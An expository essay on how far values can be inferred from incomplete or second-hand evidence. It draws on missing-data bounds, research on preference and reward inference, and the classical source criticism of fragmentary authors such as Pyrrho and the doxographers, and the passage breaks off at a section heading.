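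Statisticians disagree about whether taking more background facts into account makes the "missing at random" assumption more believable. Donald Rubin, who popularised the term, argued that it does. Dominitz and Manski reply that this has no general basis, since data can be missing at random overall and stop being so once a further fact is included. They prefer assumptions that limit how different the missing cases can be, like the one in the third row of the table.

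A reader can also combine sources. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of three doctors whose records put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in every range, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the widest range, so even a badly damaged archive may be worth consulting. Applying the method to letters requires assuming that the writer endorsed toleration equally often to each correspondent, which is doubtful for a politician.

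Manski calls the underlying trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

### Why complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough

If the missing letters turned up, the reader would know how often the politician endorsed toleration, but not whether the politician valued it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this gap can remain even for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

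They call this complete pattern of behaviour the policy, π, and explain it with two components. The reward function, R, scores actions by how much the person values them. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that any values at all can fit. Whatever R is, the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Consider a philosopher who eats lentils every night when better food is available. At least four explanations fit:

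- The philosopher values frugality and acts sensibly on that value.
- The philosopher values luxury and reliably does the opposite of what would secure it.
- The philosopher values nothing and eats lentils by reflex.
- The philosopher values doing exactly what they do, in every situation, and nothing else.

All four will always predict the same dinners. Ambiguity about values alone is easier to resolve. If an observer can assume that people choose the best option available, watching them in sufficiently varied circumstances will eventually reveal what they value, apart from differences of scale that don't affect any choice. When the person's rationality is also unknown, no amount of variety will resolve the ambiguity.

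Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the reflex explanation or the one about valuing whatever one does, because both are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be turned into a description of the behaviour by applying its planner to its values, which takes very little extra code. No fitting explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and these two explanations add only a line or two of code to it.

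Simplicity also fails to distinguish the lover of frugality from the perverse lover of luxury. A programmer can turn one explanation into the other by reversing both the values and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

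Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They point out that a reasonable account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Manski doubts the preference for simplicity more generally, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

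People regularly judge one another's values, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions.

In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. Her choice fits two explanations. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because of his confident manner, that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only by assuming that the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. A private diary would help a biographer in a similar way, but the biographer would have to make a similar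 assumption about its words.

### Adding a reporter

When we know a philosopher through a student's notes, there is another unknown, s, which stands for whatever the student did to turn the teacher's conduct, p(R), into a text, T. An explanation now has to satisfy s(p(R)) = T, and the reader has only T.

Suppose the student wrote that the teacher called wealth worthless. The teacher may have believed this and said so, and the student recorded it accurately. The teacher may have valued wealth but hidden this from pupils, and the student accurately recorded the pretence. Or the teacher may never have discussed wealth, and the student, who despised it, made up the remark. If the text is equally likely under each account, reading it doesn't change their relative odds.

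This illustrates how the problem grows but doesn't prove it, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs cover only values and planners. For any teacher and any text, some reporter could have produced that text, because a student might write the same thing whatever they heard. But a preference for simplicity might not treat all such students alike, and a proof would have to specify what counts as a simple reporter.

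Different evidence would count against each story. If a second student independently recalled the remark, it would be much less likely that the first had invented it, but this wouldn't help to detect a teacher who deceived the whole class. The teacher's account books might reveal the deception, but they wouldn't show whether the student had quoted the lecture correctly.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

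Scholars usually assume something like the model in Jeon and colleagues' work, in which people usually choose what they think best and sometimes make mistakes. They don't usually consider that a philosopher might have pursued the opposite of everything he or she valued. The model is only roughly true, so it matters whether a small error in it leads to only a small error in the values inferred from it.

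Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in a learner's model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the values it infers. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose values are very far from those inferred. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of values, so it has no upper limit if that distance has none. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the points the learner observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

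They also proved a more encouraging result. Let D be the average mismatch between the person's actual choice probabilities and those in the model, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × D

so halving the mismatch halves the greatest possible error. The main condition is strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that changing a value steadily in one direction can't make an option less attractive and then more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, valuing chocolate more should never make them choose vanilla. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that, given the right model of the person's behaviour, only one set of values fits the data best.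 This sets aside the ordinary kind of ambiguity, in which several sets of values would lead to the same choices.

In their experiments, errors about values shrank as the model of people's behavior improved. One test used recordings of ten people playing a computer game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that expected near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land, but its estimates improved steadily as its model became more like the real players.

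Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, which is by the numerical difference between sets of values. Doubling all of a person's values creates a large difference but leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Very weak values and their exact opposites differ little numerically, even though they produce opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate therefore compare sets of values by the rankings of whole courses of action they produce.

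They found that, on this measure, the model of noisy choice tolerates an error if and only if the person behaves just as the model would predict for someone with slightly different values. Many plausible errors don't meet this condition. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the values it infers are not guaranteed to be even roughly correct.

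Some very different values produce identical conduct. Suppose a person receives a reward for entering a situation and an equivalent penalty, adjusted for the delay, for leaving it. If the adjustment uses the right discount rate, the two cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. Even a slightly wrong rate leaves a remainder, which is enormous if the reward is enormous.

The model does tolerate any error about β, the reliability with which people act on their values. In the case Skalse and Abate consider, the learner knows the person's behaviour completely, and a wrong β scales all the inferred values up or down together. This result doesn't cover the earlier example of the traveller and the purse, in which a lower β made the learner less confident, because that learner saw only one choice.

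The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee when almost any values are possible, while the learner in Hong and colleagues' experiments was looking for a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of possible values may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true ones. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about the options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

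Recent work has clarified which errors are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, so that a nearby set of values explains the expert's behaviour. With enough data, the values a learner infers then work about as well in new settings as the expert does. Skalse and Abate's condition allows this kind of error. For other cases, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that a learner with the wrong model will still arrive at a well-defined set of values, but they may not be the person's own, so a clear and stable answer is not evidence that the model was right.

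Missing context can also make a sensible person look inconsistent. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B and make a mistake a quarter of the time. A reader could accept that explanation, or trust the doctors and conclude that the records left something out. Benac and colleagues' method assumes the doctors chose well and calculates the smallest amount of unrecorded information that would make their choices look right, but it can't recover the information itself. If anecdotes show a philosopher refusing three gifts and accepting a fourth, a reader might similarly ask how much the anecdotes would have to omit for all four decisions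 to make sense.

### What could support the assumptions

Outside evidence is the best support for assumptions about missing papers. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could follow up people who didn't respond and compare polls with election results, to learn how much non-respondents usually differ from respondents. For an archive, similar evidence could come from letters found elsewhere. If 20 of the politician's missing letters turned up in a correspondent's attic and eight endorsed toleration, the possible range for all 100 would shrink from 30–90 per cent to 38–78 per cent, whatever the correspondent's reasons for keeping them. The find would also suggest that letters endorsing toleration were over-represented in the original archive, though the correspondent may have been selective too.

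If the reader assumes that a person was roughly rational, evidence from varied circumstances can support conclusions about that person's values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that values learned across sufficiently different environments carry over to new ones, even if the learner can't completely identify those values. A philosopher who lived simply in poverty, in wealth and in exile is much easier to interpret than one who was always poor.

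A person's behaviour alone can't establish that they are roughly rational. The main reason to assume it is that people who know one another well tend to agree about who is being sensible, and this reason is weaker for subjects who lived long ago. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Readers who disagree about whether anyone could sensibly choose poverty will draw different conclusions from a story about a philosopher who gave away an inheritance, and the story can't show which of them is right.

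Assumptions about the reporter are easier to test, because a student or compiler who misreported one author may also have misreported others whose books survive, and those reports can be checked against the books.

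## How does a report's path to us limit what it shows?

A sentence about a philosopher's values may have passed through four or five people before it reached the book that survives, so anyone who wants to test a reporter first has to find out who the reporter was. The path also affects how much weight to give agreement between reports, because five books that agree may all have drawn on a sixth.

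### What quotation does to a passage

Modern collections of fragments print each quoted passage under the lost author's name, which makes it look like a piece of the original text. Brunt (1980), in *On Historical Fragments and Epitomes*, warned historians against reading the passages this way. Every such collection, he wrote, "abounds in mere allusions, paraphrases, and condensations", which often give a poor idea of what the author wrote.

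Even accurate fragments can be an unrepresentative sample of a work. The ancient critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus reported that the historian Theopompus tried to expose the secrets behind political events. Brunt saw no reason to doubt this, but the surviving fragments hardly show it, so he concluded that they are "not at all representative". He made a similar point about Duris of Samos, whose history of Greece ran to at least 23 books. Most of the fragments are trivia, but a work that long can't have been mainly trivia.

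Guido Schepens, quoted in Berti's *Fragmentary Texts and the Digital Revolution* (2021), calls a later work that preserves a lost author's words a "cover-text". He chose the term because "cover" has several meanings. The later author protects the earlier one's words from being lost, may conceal them by paraphrasing or by not marking where a quotation stops, and encloses them in a new setting that can change their meaning. Schepens adds that ancient historians usually borrowed from their predecessors without naming them. They tended to give a name when they disagreed or wanted to show that they knew better. The passages that name a lost author therefore overrepresent the opinions that later writers disliked, compared with those they quietly accepted.

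The interests of the cover-text's author matter just as much. Polybius wrote mainly about war and politics, and enough of his history survives for readers to know this. Hau (2021), in *The Fragments of Polybius Compared with Those of the 'Tragic' Historians*, counted later Greek writers' citations of him. Athenaeus, the author of the dinner-table dialogue, cites him 36 times, and 14 of these citations concern luxury. The proportion is about the same in Athenaeus' citations of Duris (9 of 24) and slightly lower for another historian, Phylarchus (14 of 43). Scholars have long dismissed Duris and Phylarchus as sensationalists, largely because of fragments like these. Plutarch, who wrote biographies of statesmen, cites Polybius 17 times, and 13 of the citations are about military or political history. Stephanus of Byzantium, who was compiling a geographical dictionary, cites him 187 times. A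 reader who had only Athenaeus could mistake Athenaeus' interest in luxury for Polybius' own, as in the case of Herodotus and Smindyrides.

Modern editors then decide where each fragment begins and ends. Berti points out that Karl Müller and Felix Jacoby, who edited the two major collections of Greek historians, extracted different stretches of text from the same passages of Plutarch's life of Theseus. Jacoby even printed one fragment of Hellanicus at two different lengths.

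Baron (2011), in *The Delimitation of Fragments in Jacoby's FGrHist*, explains how an emendation and an editor's cut made Duris of Samos look like a pupil of Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor. In the manuscript of Athenaeus, the pupil is a Macedonian named Hippolochus, who lived in the time of Lynceus and Duris. In the early nineteenth century the scholar Adamantios Korais changed one letter, turning "pupil" into "pupils", so that the word described Lynceus and Duris instead. Jacoby printed the emended words without the start of the sentence, which left out Hippolochus. No other passage connects Duris directly with Theophrastus, but the supposed connection became one of the main supports for a modern theory that Duris belonged to a school of "tragic history", which applied the ideas of Aristotle's followers about tragedy to the writing of history.

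### Why five reports may be worth only one

Source criticism tries to establish who copied whom, usually from shared wording, order and mistakes. Brunt gives the example of Strabo and Arrian, who list various authorities' statements about the size of India in the same order, evidently because both took the list from the geographer Eratosthenes. An author who cites many authorities may not have read them. Plutarch cites thirteen in his life of Aristides, but Brunt thinks it obvious that he did not check thirteen sets of papyri. The Suda, a Byzantine encyclopedia, cites Polybius 283 times, but Hau notes that it took most of its citations from the excerpts made for Constantine Porphyrogenitus.

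Whether reports are independent of one another greatly affects what a reader should believe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain philosopher despised wealth, then finds five reports that he did. Each report is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reporters worked independently, the reader should multiply the odds by three five times, which raises them from 1:9 to 27:1, a probability of 96 per cent. If four of the reporters copied the fifth, the reader should multiply only once, which gives odds of 1:3, or 25 per cent. If the five reports go back to two independent sources, the probability is 50 per cent, and if they go back to three, it is 75 per cent.

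Readers seldom know for certain whether reporters copied one another, and even a small chance that they did removes most of the benefit of having five reports. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true before seeing five reports of it, and each independent reporter would make the claim with probability 3/4 if it were true and 1/4 if it were false. If the reader thinks copying and independence equally likely, the five reports should leave them only 30 per cent confident in the claim. If they were 90 per cent sure beforehand that the reporters were independent, they should still be only 55 per cent confident. This is because, if the claim is false, five independent reporters would all make it about once in a thousand times, but one mistaken reporter with four copyists would produce the same agreement a quarter of the time.

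### Diels's family tree of reports

Editors' standard method for tracing how manuscripts are related is to look for shared mistakes. If two copies contain the same peculiar mistake, both probably inherited it from an earlier copy. By comparing many manuscripts, an editor can draw a stemma, or family tree, and work back towards their lost common ancestor. In 1879 Hermann Diels, building on a hypothesis from his teacher Hermann Usener, applied much the same reasoning to ancient reports of what philosophers thought about nature.

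Diels began with two late works that report many of the same opinions in nearly the same words. One is a summary in five books from the second century CE. It survives among Plutarch's works, but Plutarch did not write it, so scholars call its author pseudo-Plutarch. The other is the anthology of Stobaeus. Each contains material the other lacks, and Diels argued that both authors had used a longer work, now lost. Theodoret, a fifth-century bishop, reports some of the same opinions and mentions Aëtius several times. Diels concluded that Aëtius had written the lost work, and then tried to trace Aëtius' sources back another four centuries.

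Jaap Mansfeld and David Runia have spent decades re-examining this reconstruction. They uphold the later part of the tree but not the simple line of descent that Diels drew for the earlier part.

| Proposed ancestor | Diels's evidence | Where the question stands |
|---|---|---|
| A source common to pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus | Nearly identical wording | Nobody disputes it |
| Aëtius, first or early second century CE, as the author of that source | Matching passages in Theodoret, who names him | Mansfeld and Runia uphold it with revisions, but others doubt it |
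| The "Older Tenets", no later than the early first century BCE | Similar material in Cicero and other Roman authors | Doubtful, since there were several earlier collections |
| A treatise in sixteen books by Theophrastus, fourth century BCE | Similar accounts of what the first philosophers thought everything was made of | Theophrastus contributed, but so did Aristotle, and the route is uncertain |

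The last step mattered most to Diels. Theophrastus was a trained philosopher who lived much closer in time to the early thinkers, so a short entry in a late compilation would be far more trustworthy if it came from him. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doxography, Mansfeld objects that Diels inferred too much from a few resemblances. Several later authors resemble Theophrastus on first principles, but that doesn't show they took the rest of their material from him. The same passages resemble Aristotle's *Metaphysics* just as closely, so the tradition might go back to Aristotle.

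A family tree may also be the wrong model for this kind of writing. A scribe copying a manuscript usually tries to reproduce it, but compilers of opinions added entries, dropped others and sometimes went back to the original books. *The Presocratics in the Doxographical Tradition* (Baltussen 2005) summarises Mansfeld and Runia's findings on the three main witnesses. Pseudo-Plutarch shortens the material and leaves out many entries. Stobaeus preserves more but regroups it. In the chapter on what the moon is made of, pseudo-Plutarch lists the Stoics third, while Stobaeus lists them after all the other thinkers who appear in both versions. Theodoret is much less accurate, and as a Christian he wanted to show that pagan philosophers contradicted one another.

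Some scholars do not accept Theodoret as a witness to the lost work. Andrei Lebedev asked in 1983 whether Aëtius had ever existed, and Michael Frede, Jean-Baptiste Gourinat and Heike Bottler have since raised their own doubts. Mansfeld replies that pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus must share a source, that Stobaeus and Theodoret must also share one, and that the two sources are indistinguishable and so must be the same. A single work is the simpler explanation, and it would be odd for Stobaeus to have used two nearly identical compilations, though two different works could still look alike in the passages that survive.

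Bottler accepts that pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus had a common source but doubts that anyone can recover Aëtius' text from them. She suggests that Stobaeus may have used a fuller version of pseudo-Plutarch than the one that survives. Jas, in *Heike Bottler, Pseudo-Plutarch und Stobaeus*, a review of her book, finds this implausible because several other writers who used pseudo-Plutarch, including the bishop Eusebius and the Arabic translator Qusta ibn Luqa, had on the whole roughly the short text that we have, so the fuller version would have had to reach only Stobaeus. Mansfeld and Runia have meanwhile reconstructed Aëtius' text. According to *Aëtiana V* (2021), a review of their edition, it runs to almost 2,400 pages and prints the lost work as one continuous text, whereas Diels had set pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus side by side.

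The compiler's name hardly matters to a reader who is counting witnesses. Suppose pseudo-Plutarch, Stobaeus, Theodoret, Qusta and a later abridgement attributed to the physician Galen all ascribe the same opinion to an early philosopher. If Mansfeld and Runia are right, the first three used Aëtius, and the other two used pseudo-Plutarch. All five reports would then depend on one compiler, and the right figure in the earlier example would be 25 per cent.

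The extra copies still help us work out what the compiler wrote. According to pseudo-Plutarch, Aristotle believed that there is enough empty space outside the universe for the heavens to breathe. Stobaeus has a longer version, in which Aristotle writes that the *Pythagoreans* believe in such a void. Whoever abridged the text left out the Pythagoreans and so attributed to Aristotle a belief he had only reported. The abridgement attributed to Galen is generally poor, but its version of this entry mentions a fiery place inside the universe, which fits the Pythagorean belief in a central fire. Jas argues that it preserves part of the original wording here. An abridger could easily make the same mistake with a moralist who described other people's values in order to discuss them.

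### From Pyrrho to Eusebius

The problems of quotation, dependence and copying all arise with Pyrrho of Elis (c. 360–270 BCE). Later sceptics, who suspended judgment about how things really are, called themselves Pyrrhonists after him. But none of Pyrrho's own writing survives. He supposedly wrote only a poem, while travelling with Alexander the Great, and it soon disappeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pyrrho*, scholars widely agree that any interpretation of his philosophy has to centre on one short passage, which reached us through three other people.

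Timon of Phlius, Pyrrho's most important follower, wrote about him as a devotee. Roughly two centuries later, Aristocles of Messene, a follower of Aristotle, summarised Timon's account to refute it. In the fourth century CE, Eusebius, the bishop of Caesarea, copied Aristocles' summary into a long work defending Christianity. Warren (2000) explains in *Aristocles' Refutations of Pyrrhonism* that Eusebius wanted to contrast the endless quarrels of pagan philosophers with the harmony of Christian thought. Eusebius also changed the order of Aristocles' chapters.

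This chain is less hopeless than it sounds. Eusebius claims to quote Aristocles word for word, and there is no reason to doubt him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Aristocles certainly paraphrases Timon, but he keeps inserting "he says", and some of the words are probably Timon's, since Greek authors used them before Timon's time and they are unlike the vocabulary of Aristocles or the later sceptics. Where other evidence allows a comparison, Aristocles also seems to have reported fairly on other philosophers he disliked. Brennan (1998), in *Pyrrho on the Criterion*, is less confident. He accepts that the rare words are Timon's but thinks Aristocles recast the passage to suit his own book. The passage includes an instruction not to trust our perceptions and opinions, and Aristocles uses forms of that verb for "trust" 18 times in his discussions of knowledge.

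In the passage, Timon says that anyone who wants to be happy must consider three questions: what things are like by nature, what attitude we should take towards them, and what will happen to those who take it. Pyrrho's answer to the first question is that things are *adiaphora*, *astathmêta* and *anepikrita*. We should therefore hold no opinions, and say of each thing that it no more is than is not. Those who take this attitude will experience first *aphasia*, which means either speechlessness or a refusal to make assertions, and then *ataraxia*, or freedom from worry.

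### The phrase that changes Pyrrho's view

The three Greek adjectives are ambiguous. *Adiaphora* can mean that things have no differences, or that we can't tell them apart. *Astathmêta* can mean unstable or unmeasurable, and *anepikrita* can mean indeterminate or impossible to determine. To choose between these meanings, scholars look to the next sentence, which is about perceptions and opinions. In the manuscripts, that sentence begins with *dia touto*, "because of this". Eduard Zeller, a nineteenth-century historian of philosophy, proposed removing three letters to give *dia to*, "because of the fact that".

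| Version | Translation |
|---|---|
| Received text | Things are equally indifferent, unmeasured and undecided. Because of this, neither our perceptions nor our opinions tell the truth or lie. |
| Zeller's emendation | Things are equally indifferent, unmeasured and undecided, because neither our perceptions nor our opinions tell the truth or lie. |

In the received text, Pyrrho starts from a claim about things and draws a conclusion about our minds. This fits what scholars call the metaphysical reading, in which he believed that reality has no definite character. With Zeller's emendation, he starts from the failings of our minds and concludes that we can't find out what things are like. This epistemological reading makes him much closer to the later sceptics. If someone believed that wealth is good, the first Pyrrho would reply that it is really no more good than bad, while the second would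 reply that it might be good but nobody can tell.

Richard Bett, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on Pyrrho, defended the received text in 1994. As Brennan summarises the argument, Bett thinks that only the metaphysical reading makes sense of the inference in the manuscripts. If we merely can't discover what things are like, we can't tell whether our opinions are true or false, but it doesn't follow that they are neither. It does follow if reality has no definite character, because then there is no fact for an opinion to match or contradict. Bett adds that scholars should not change the text to produce a better sceptical argument, because that would assume that Pyrrho was a sceptic. He also holds that the verb *alêtheuein* means just "tell the truth". Defenders of the emendation need it to mean "tell the truth reliably", since a sceptic would say that our senses are unreliable, not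 that they are never right.

Brennan replies that Bett's inference also needs a hidden assumption. If a rose is only indefinitely red, "the rose is red" might still be true, just as it can be true to call a table flat when it is only roughly flat. To rule this out, Bett has to assume that whenever we see a red rose, we see it as *definitely* red. But a defender of the sceptical reading could equally assume that whenever we see a red rose, we take ourselves to have *discovered* that it is red, which is never true if nothing can be discovered. Bett also assumes that an opinion is false only if its opposite holds, and by the same rule the perception is not false on the sceptical reading either. The received text therefore makes as much sense on one reading as on the other, as long as we grant each side its assumption.

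Brennan also considers why Aristocles discussed Pyrrho. In their probable original order, Aristocles' chapters survey what different schools thought people should trust. The followers of Protagoras trusted the senses and rejected reason, Parmenides and his school did the opposite, and Aristocles trusted both. The Pyrrhonists complete the survey because they trusted neither. In this context, it would be natural to say that perceptions and opinions are unreliable, but strange to say that none of them is either true or false. Elsewhere, Aristocles uses *alêtheuein* in the sense that Bett rules out, applying it to scales that give the right weight every time because they are in good condition and properly used.

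The grammar gives another reason to emend. The received text lacks a connecting word that Greek would normally have here, and has an unusual form of "neither". Zeller's change removes both oddities. Brennan supposes, without claiming exact figures, that each oddity occurs once in a hundred comparable sentences, so the two would occur together about once in 10,000. A single slip by a copyist would explain both, and would have been easy to make because *dia touto* appears again in the next line.

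The one-in-10,000 chance must be compared with the chance that a copyist made the slip. If copyists would make it once in a thousand times, and the two versions were equally plausible to begin with, the odds favour Zeller by 10 to 1. If they would make it once in 100,000 times, the odds favour the manuscripts by the same margin. Multiplying the two one-in-a-hundred chances is also valid only if the oddities are independent. Brennan thinks they are, but an author hurriedly condensing someone else's argument might have been prone to both.

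To address the question, Warren examines the several pages in which Aristocles goes on to attack Pyrrho's position. Aristocles twice summarizes the argument there, each time going straight from the claim that all things are indifferent to the advice not to trust or hold opinions. Someone shortening an argument is more likely to skip a middle step than the starting point, so the argument probably began with the claim about things, as it does in the received text. Aristocles also directs his objections at that claim, never at the claim about perceptions. In places he switches from the adjective *adiaphora* to an ordinary verb meaning "differ", which is hard to read as "can be told apart".

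This is good evidence of what Aristocles read, but it can't show what Timon wrote. Warren acknowledges that a copyist may have made the mistake before the text reached Aristocles, and that nobody can confirm this or rule it out. Supporters of the emendation can also argue that Aristocles attacked the conclusion to discredit the premise. Brennan and Warren both use Aristocles to decide how the sentence should read, but his purpose in writing favours one version and his objections favour the other.

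Scholars have reached no consensus. Choosing a text may not settle how to read it, since at least one recent interpreter keeps the received text and still takes Pyrrho to be talking about the limits of our knowledge. In that interpretation, an opinion could be true or false only if it described how things really are, and ours describe only how they appear. Neither version gives a full argument, because the received text gives no reason to think that things are indifferent and the emended text gives no reason to think that our perceptions are unreliable.

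### What Pyrrho valued

Much of the passage may not be about Pyrrho. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristocles writes "Timon says that Pyrrho says" only once, for the statement that things are indifferent, unmeasured and undecided. Elsewhere he attributes the claims only to Timon, perhaps as shorthand. But Jacques Brunschwig and Stéphane Marchand have argued that the rest, including the disputed remark about perceptions and opinions, could be Timon's own philosophy. Pyrrho might then have been making a more modest point about values, such as that nothing is really good or bad, or that we can't tell whether it is. Diogenes Laertius gives this some support. He reports that Pyrrho denied that anything is really one way rather than another, but all his examples are moral, such as just and unjust.

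Other authors add less evidence about Pyrrho than we might expect from how many there are. Cicero mentions him about ten times and says that Pyrrho considered virtue the only good. But Cicero nearly always mentions him together with Aristo, an unorthodox Stoic who did hold that view, and always on the same one or two points. According to the encyclopedia, Cicero probably relied on a single source with little about Pyrrho individually, and mistakenly credited him with Aristo's belief. The ten mentions should therefore count as one fairly weak piece of evidence.

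Punctuation can also change what a report shows about a person's values. The later sceptic Sextus Empiricus quotes four lines of Timon's verse, in which the speaker, who may be Pyrrho, describes "the nature of the divine and the good". With a comma after the third line, the speaker says that this nature is eternal and is the source of the most even-tempered life, so Pyrrho seems to believe in an eternal good. In 1980 Myles Burnyeat proposed removing the comma. The speaker then says only that the divine and the good consist in whatever makes a life most even-tempered, which praises calm without claiming that an eternal good exists.

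We can be more confident that Pyrrho valued tranquillity. Aristocles' summary ends with it, whichever text and reading we adopt. Timon praises Pyrrho for it in his poems, and so do most of the anecdotes, many of which probably come from Antigonus of Carystus, a biographer of the next generation or so. Pyrrho reportedly kept calm on a ship in a storm, did not flinch during surgery, and washed a pig without caring who saw him. But Antigonus was not a careful historian. He also wrote that Pyrrho distrusted his senses so much that friends had to save him from cliffs, wagons and dogs, which looks like a hostile joke about scepticism retold as biography. Aenesidemus, who revived Pyrrhonism in the first century BCE, insisted that Pyrrho behaved sensibly.

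The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the portrait consistent enough to accept tranquillity at least as an ideal that Pyrrho pursued with unusual success. How strongly the consistency supports this depends on where Antigonus got his stories. If he talked to people in Elis who remembered Pyrrho, he and Timon are two separate witnesses. If he based his portrait on Timon's poems, the only witness is Timon, who was a devotee of Pyrrho.

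## How can the changes made by editors and reporters be measured?

Calibration means measuring a reporter's accuracy where the original survives, then using the result to judge their reports of lost originals. This is possible for many ancient reporters because they quoted surviving books as well as lost ones. Timon's portrait of Pyrrho can't be checked against Pyrrho's own books, because there are no books by Pyrrho.

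Changes can be measured by collecting the passages in which a reporter cites a surviving work, comparing each with its original, and noting what the reporter kept, cut, reworded or moved. Hau considers this the best way to learn how ancient writers handled the historians they cited. If the same kinds of change recur, the reader should expect them in the reports that nobody can check against an original.

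### What carries over to a lost author

Suppose a compiler often reports that historians condemned luxury. Comparison with their surviving books shows that the compiler reports a condemnation for 90 per cent of the passages that contain one, and for 30 per cent of those that merely describe rich living. If half of these passages condemn luxury, three-quarters of the reported condemnations are genuine.

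The two error rates carry over to a lost historian, but that three-quarters does not, because it also depends on how often the original author condemned luxury. If only one in ten of the lost historian's passages on luxury condemned it, the same compiler, with the same error rates, would report 9 genuine condemnations for every 27 false ones, so only a quarter of the reported condemnations would be genuine. The reader therefore needs some idea of how often the lost historian moralised.

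Small samples also make distortion hard to measure. Hau could check only nine of the 36 passages in which Athenaeus, the author of the dinner-table dialogue, cites Polybius, and found no serious distortion in any of them. This is some evidence that Athenaeus is reliable, but a reporter who seriously distorted 28 per cent of passages would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no serious distortion in a sample of nine.

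The method also assumes that the reporter treated lost and surviving authors alike, which might be false for several reasons. A reporter may have read one author's book and known another's only through excerpts. Famous books were more likely to survive, and someone misquoting a famous book was more likely to be caught. The reporter's feelings about an author also matter. Polybius quoted his rival Phylarchus to attack him, and Kurpios (2020) points out that scholars have paid little attention to how accurate those quotations are. Checking how Polybius treated authors he admired would not show whether he quoted Phylarchus accurately.

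Even comparing a quotation with the original can be misleading. Hau warns that a search of Polybius' text for phrases in Athenaeus will find some perfect matches that don't show Athenaeus quoted accurately, because modern editors filled gaps in Polybius with Athenaeus' quotations.

### Aëtius on Plato and Aristotle

Aëtius' summaries of philosophers' opinions, as scholars have reconstructed them, include entries on Plato and Aristotle, whose works survive. According to one entry, Plato recognised three principles: god, matter and the idea, or form, which is an incorporeal substance in the thoughts and imaginings of god. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world by looking to an eternal model, which on the usual reading exists independently of him. Later Platonists moved the forms into god's mind, and the entry attributes their version to Plato.

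The change affects more than physics. The craftsman in the *Timaeus* is good, wants the world to be as good as possible, and works to a standard he did not invent. A reader who had only the entry might conclude that Plato thought the standard was god's own idea.

In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle denies that there is any place, void or time outside the universe, which also confirms that pseudo-Plutarch was wrong to credit him with the Pythagoreans' belief in a void there. Whoever abridged Aëtius' text introduced the error. A calibration that treated Aëtius and the abridger as one source would overstate Aëtius' errors and understate the abridger's.

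According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the warning that entries on lost philosophers must also be distorted goes back to the sixteenth-century scholar Xylander. The warning is sound, but the amount of distortion may differ between philosophers. Plato's followers kept updating his doctrines for centuries. An early philosopher without a school was less subject to such updating, though compilers may still have restated his views in Aristotle's vocabulary. Aëtius' entries also concern natural philosophy, so they give only indirect evidence of how a compiler would have treated ethics.

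### Polybius as he would look in fragments

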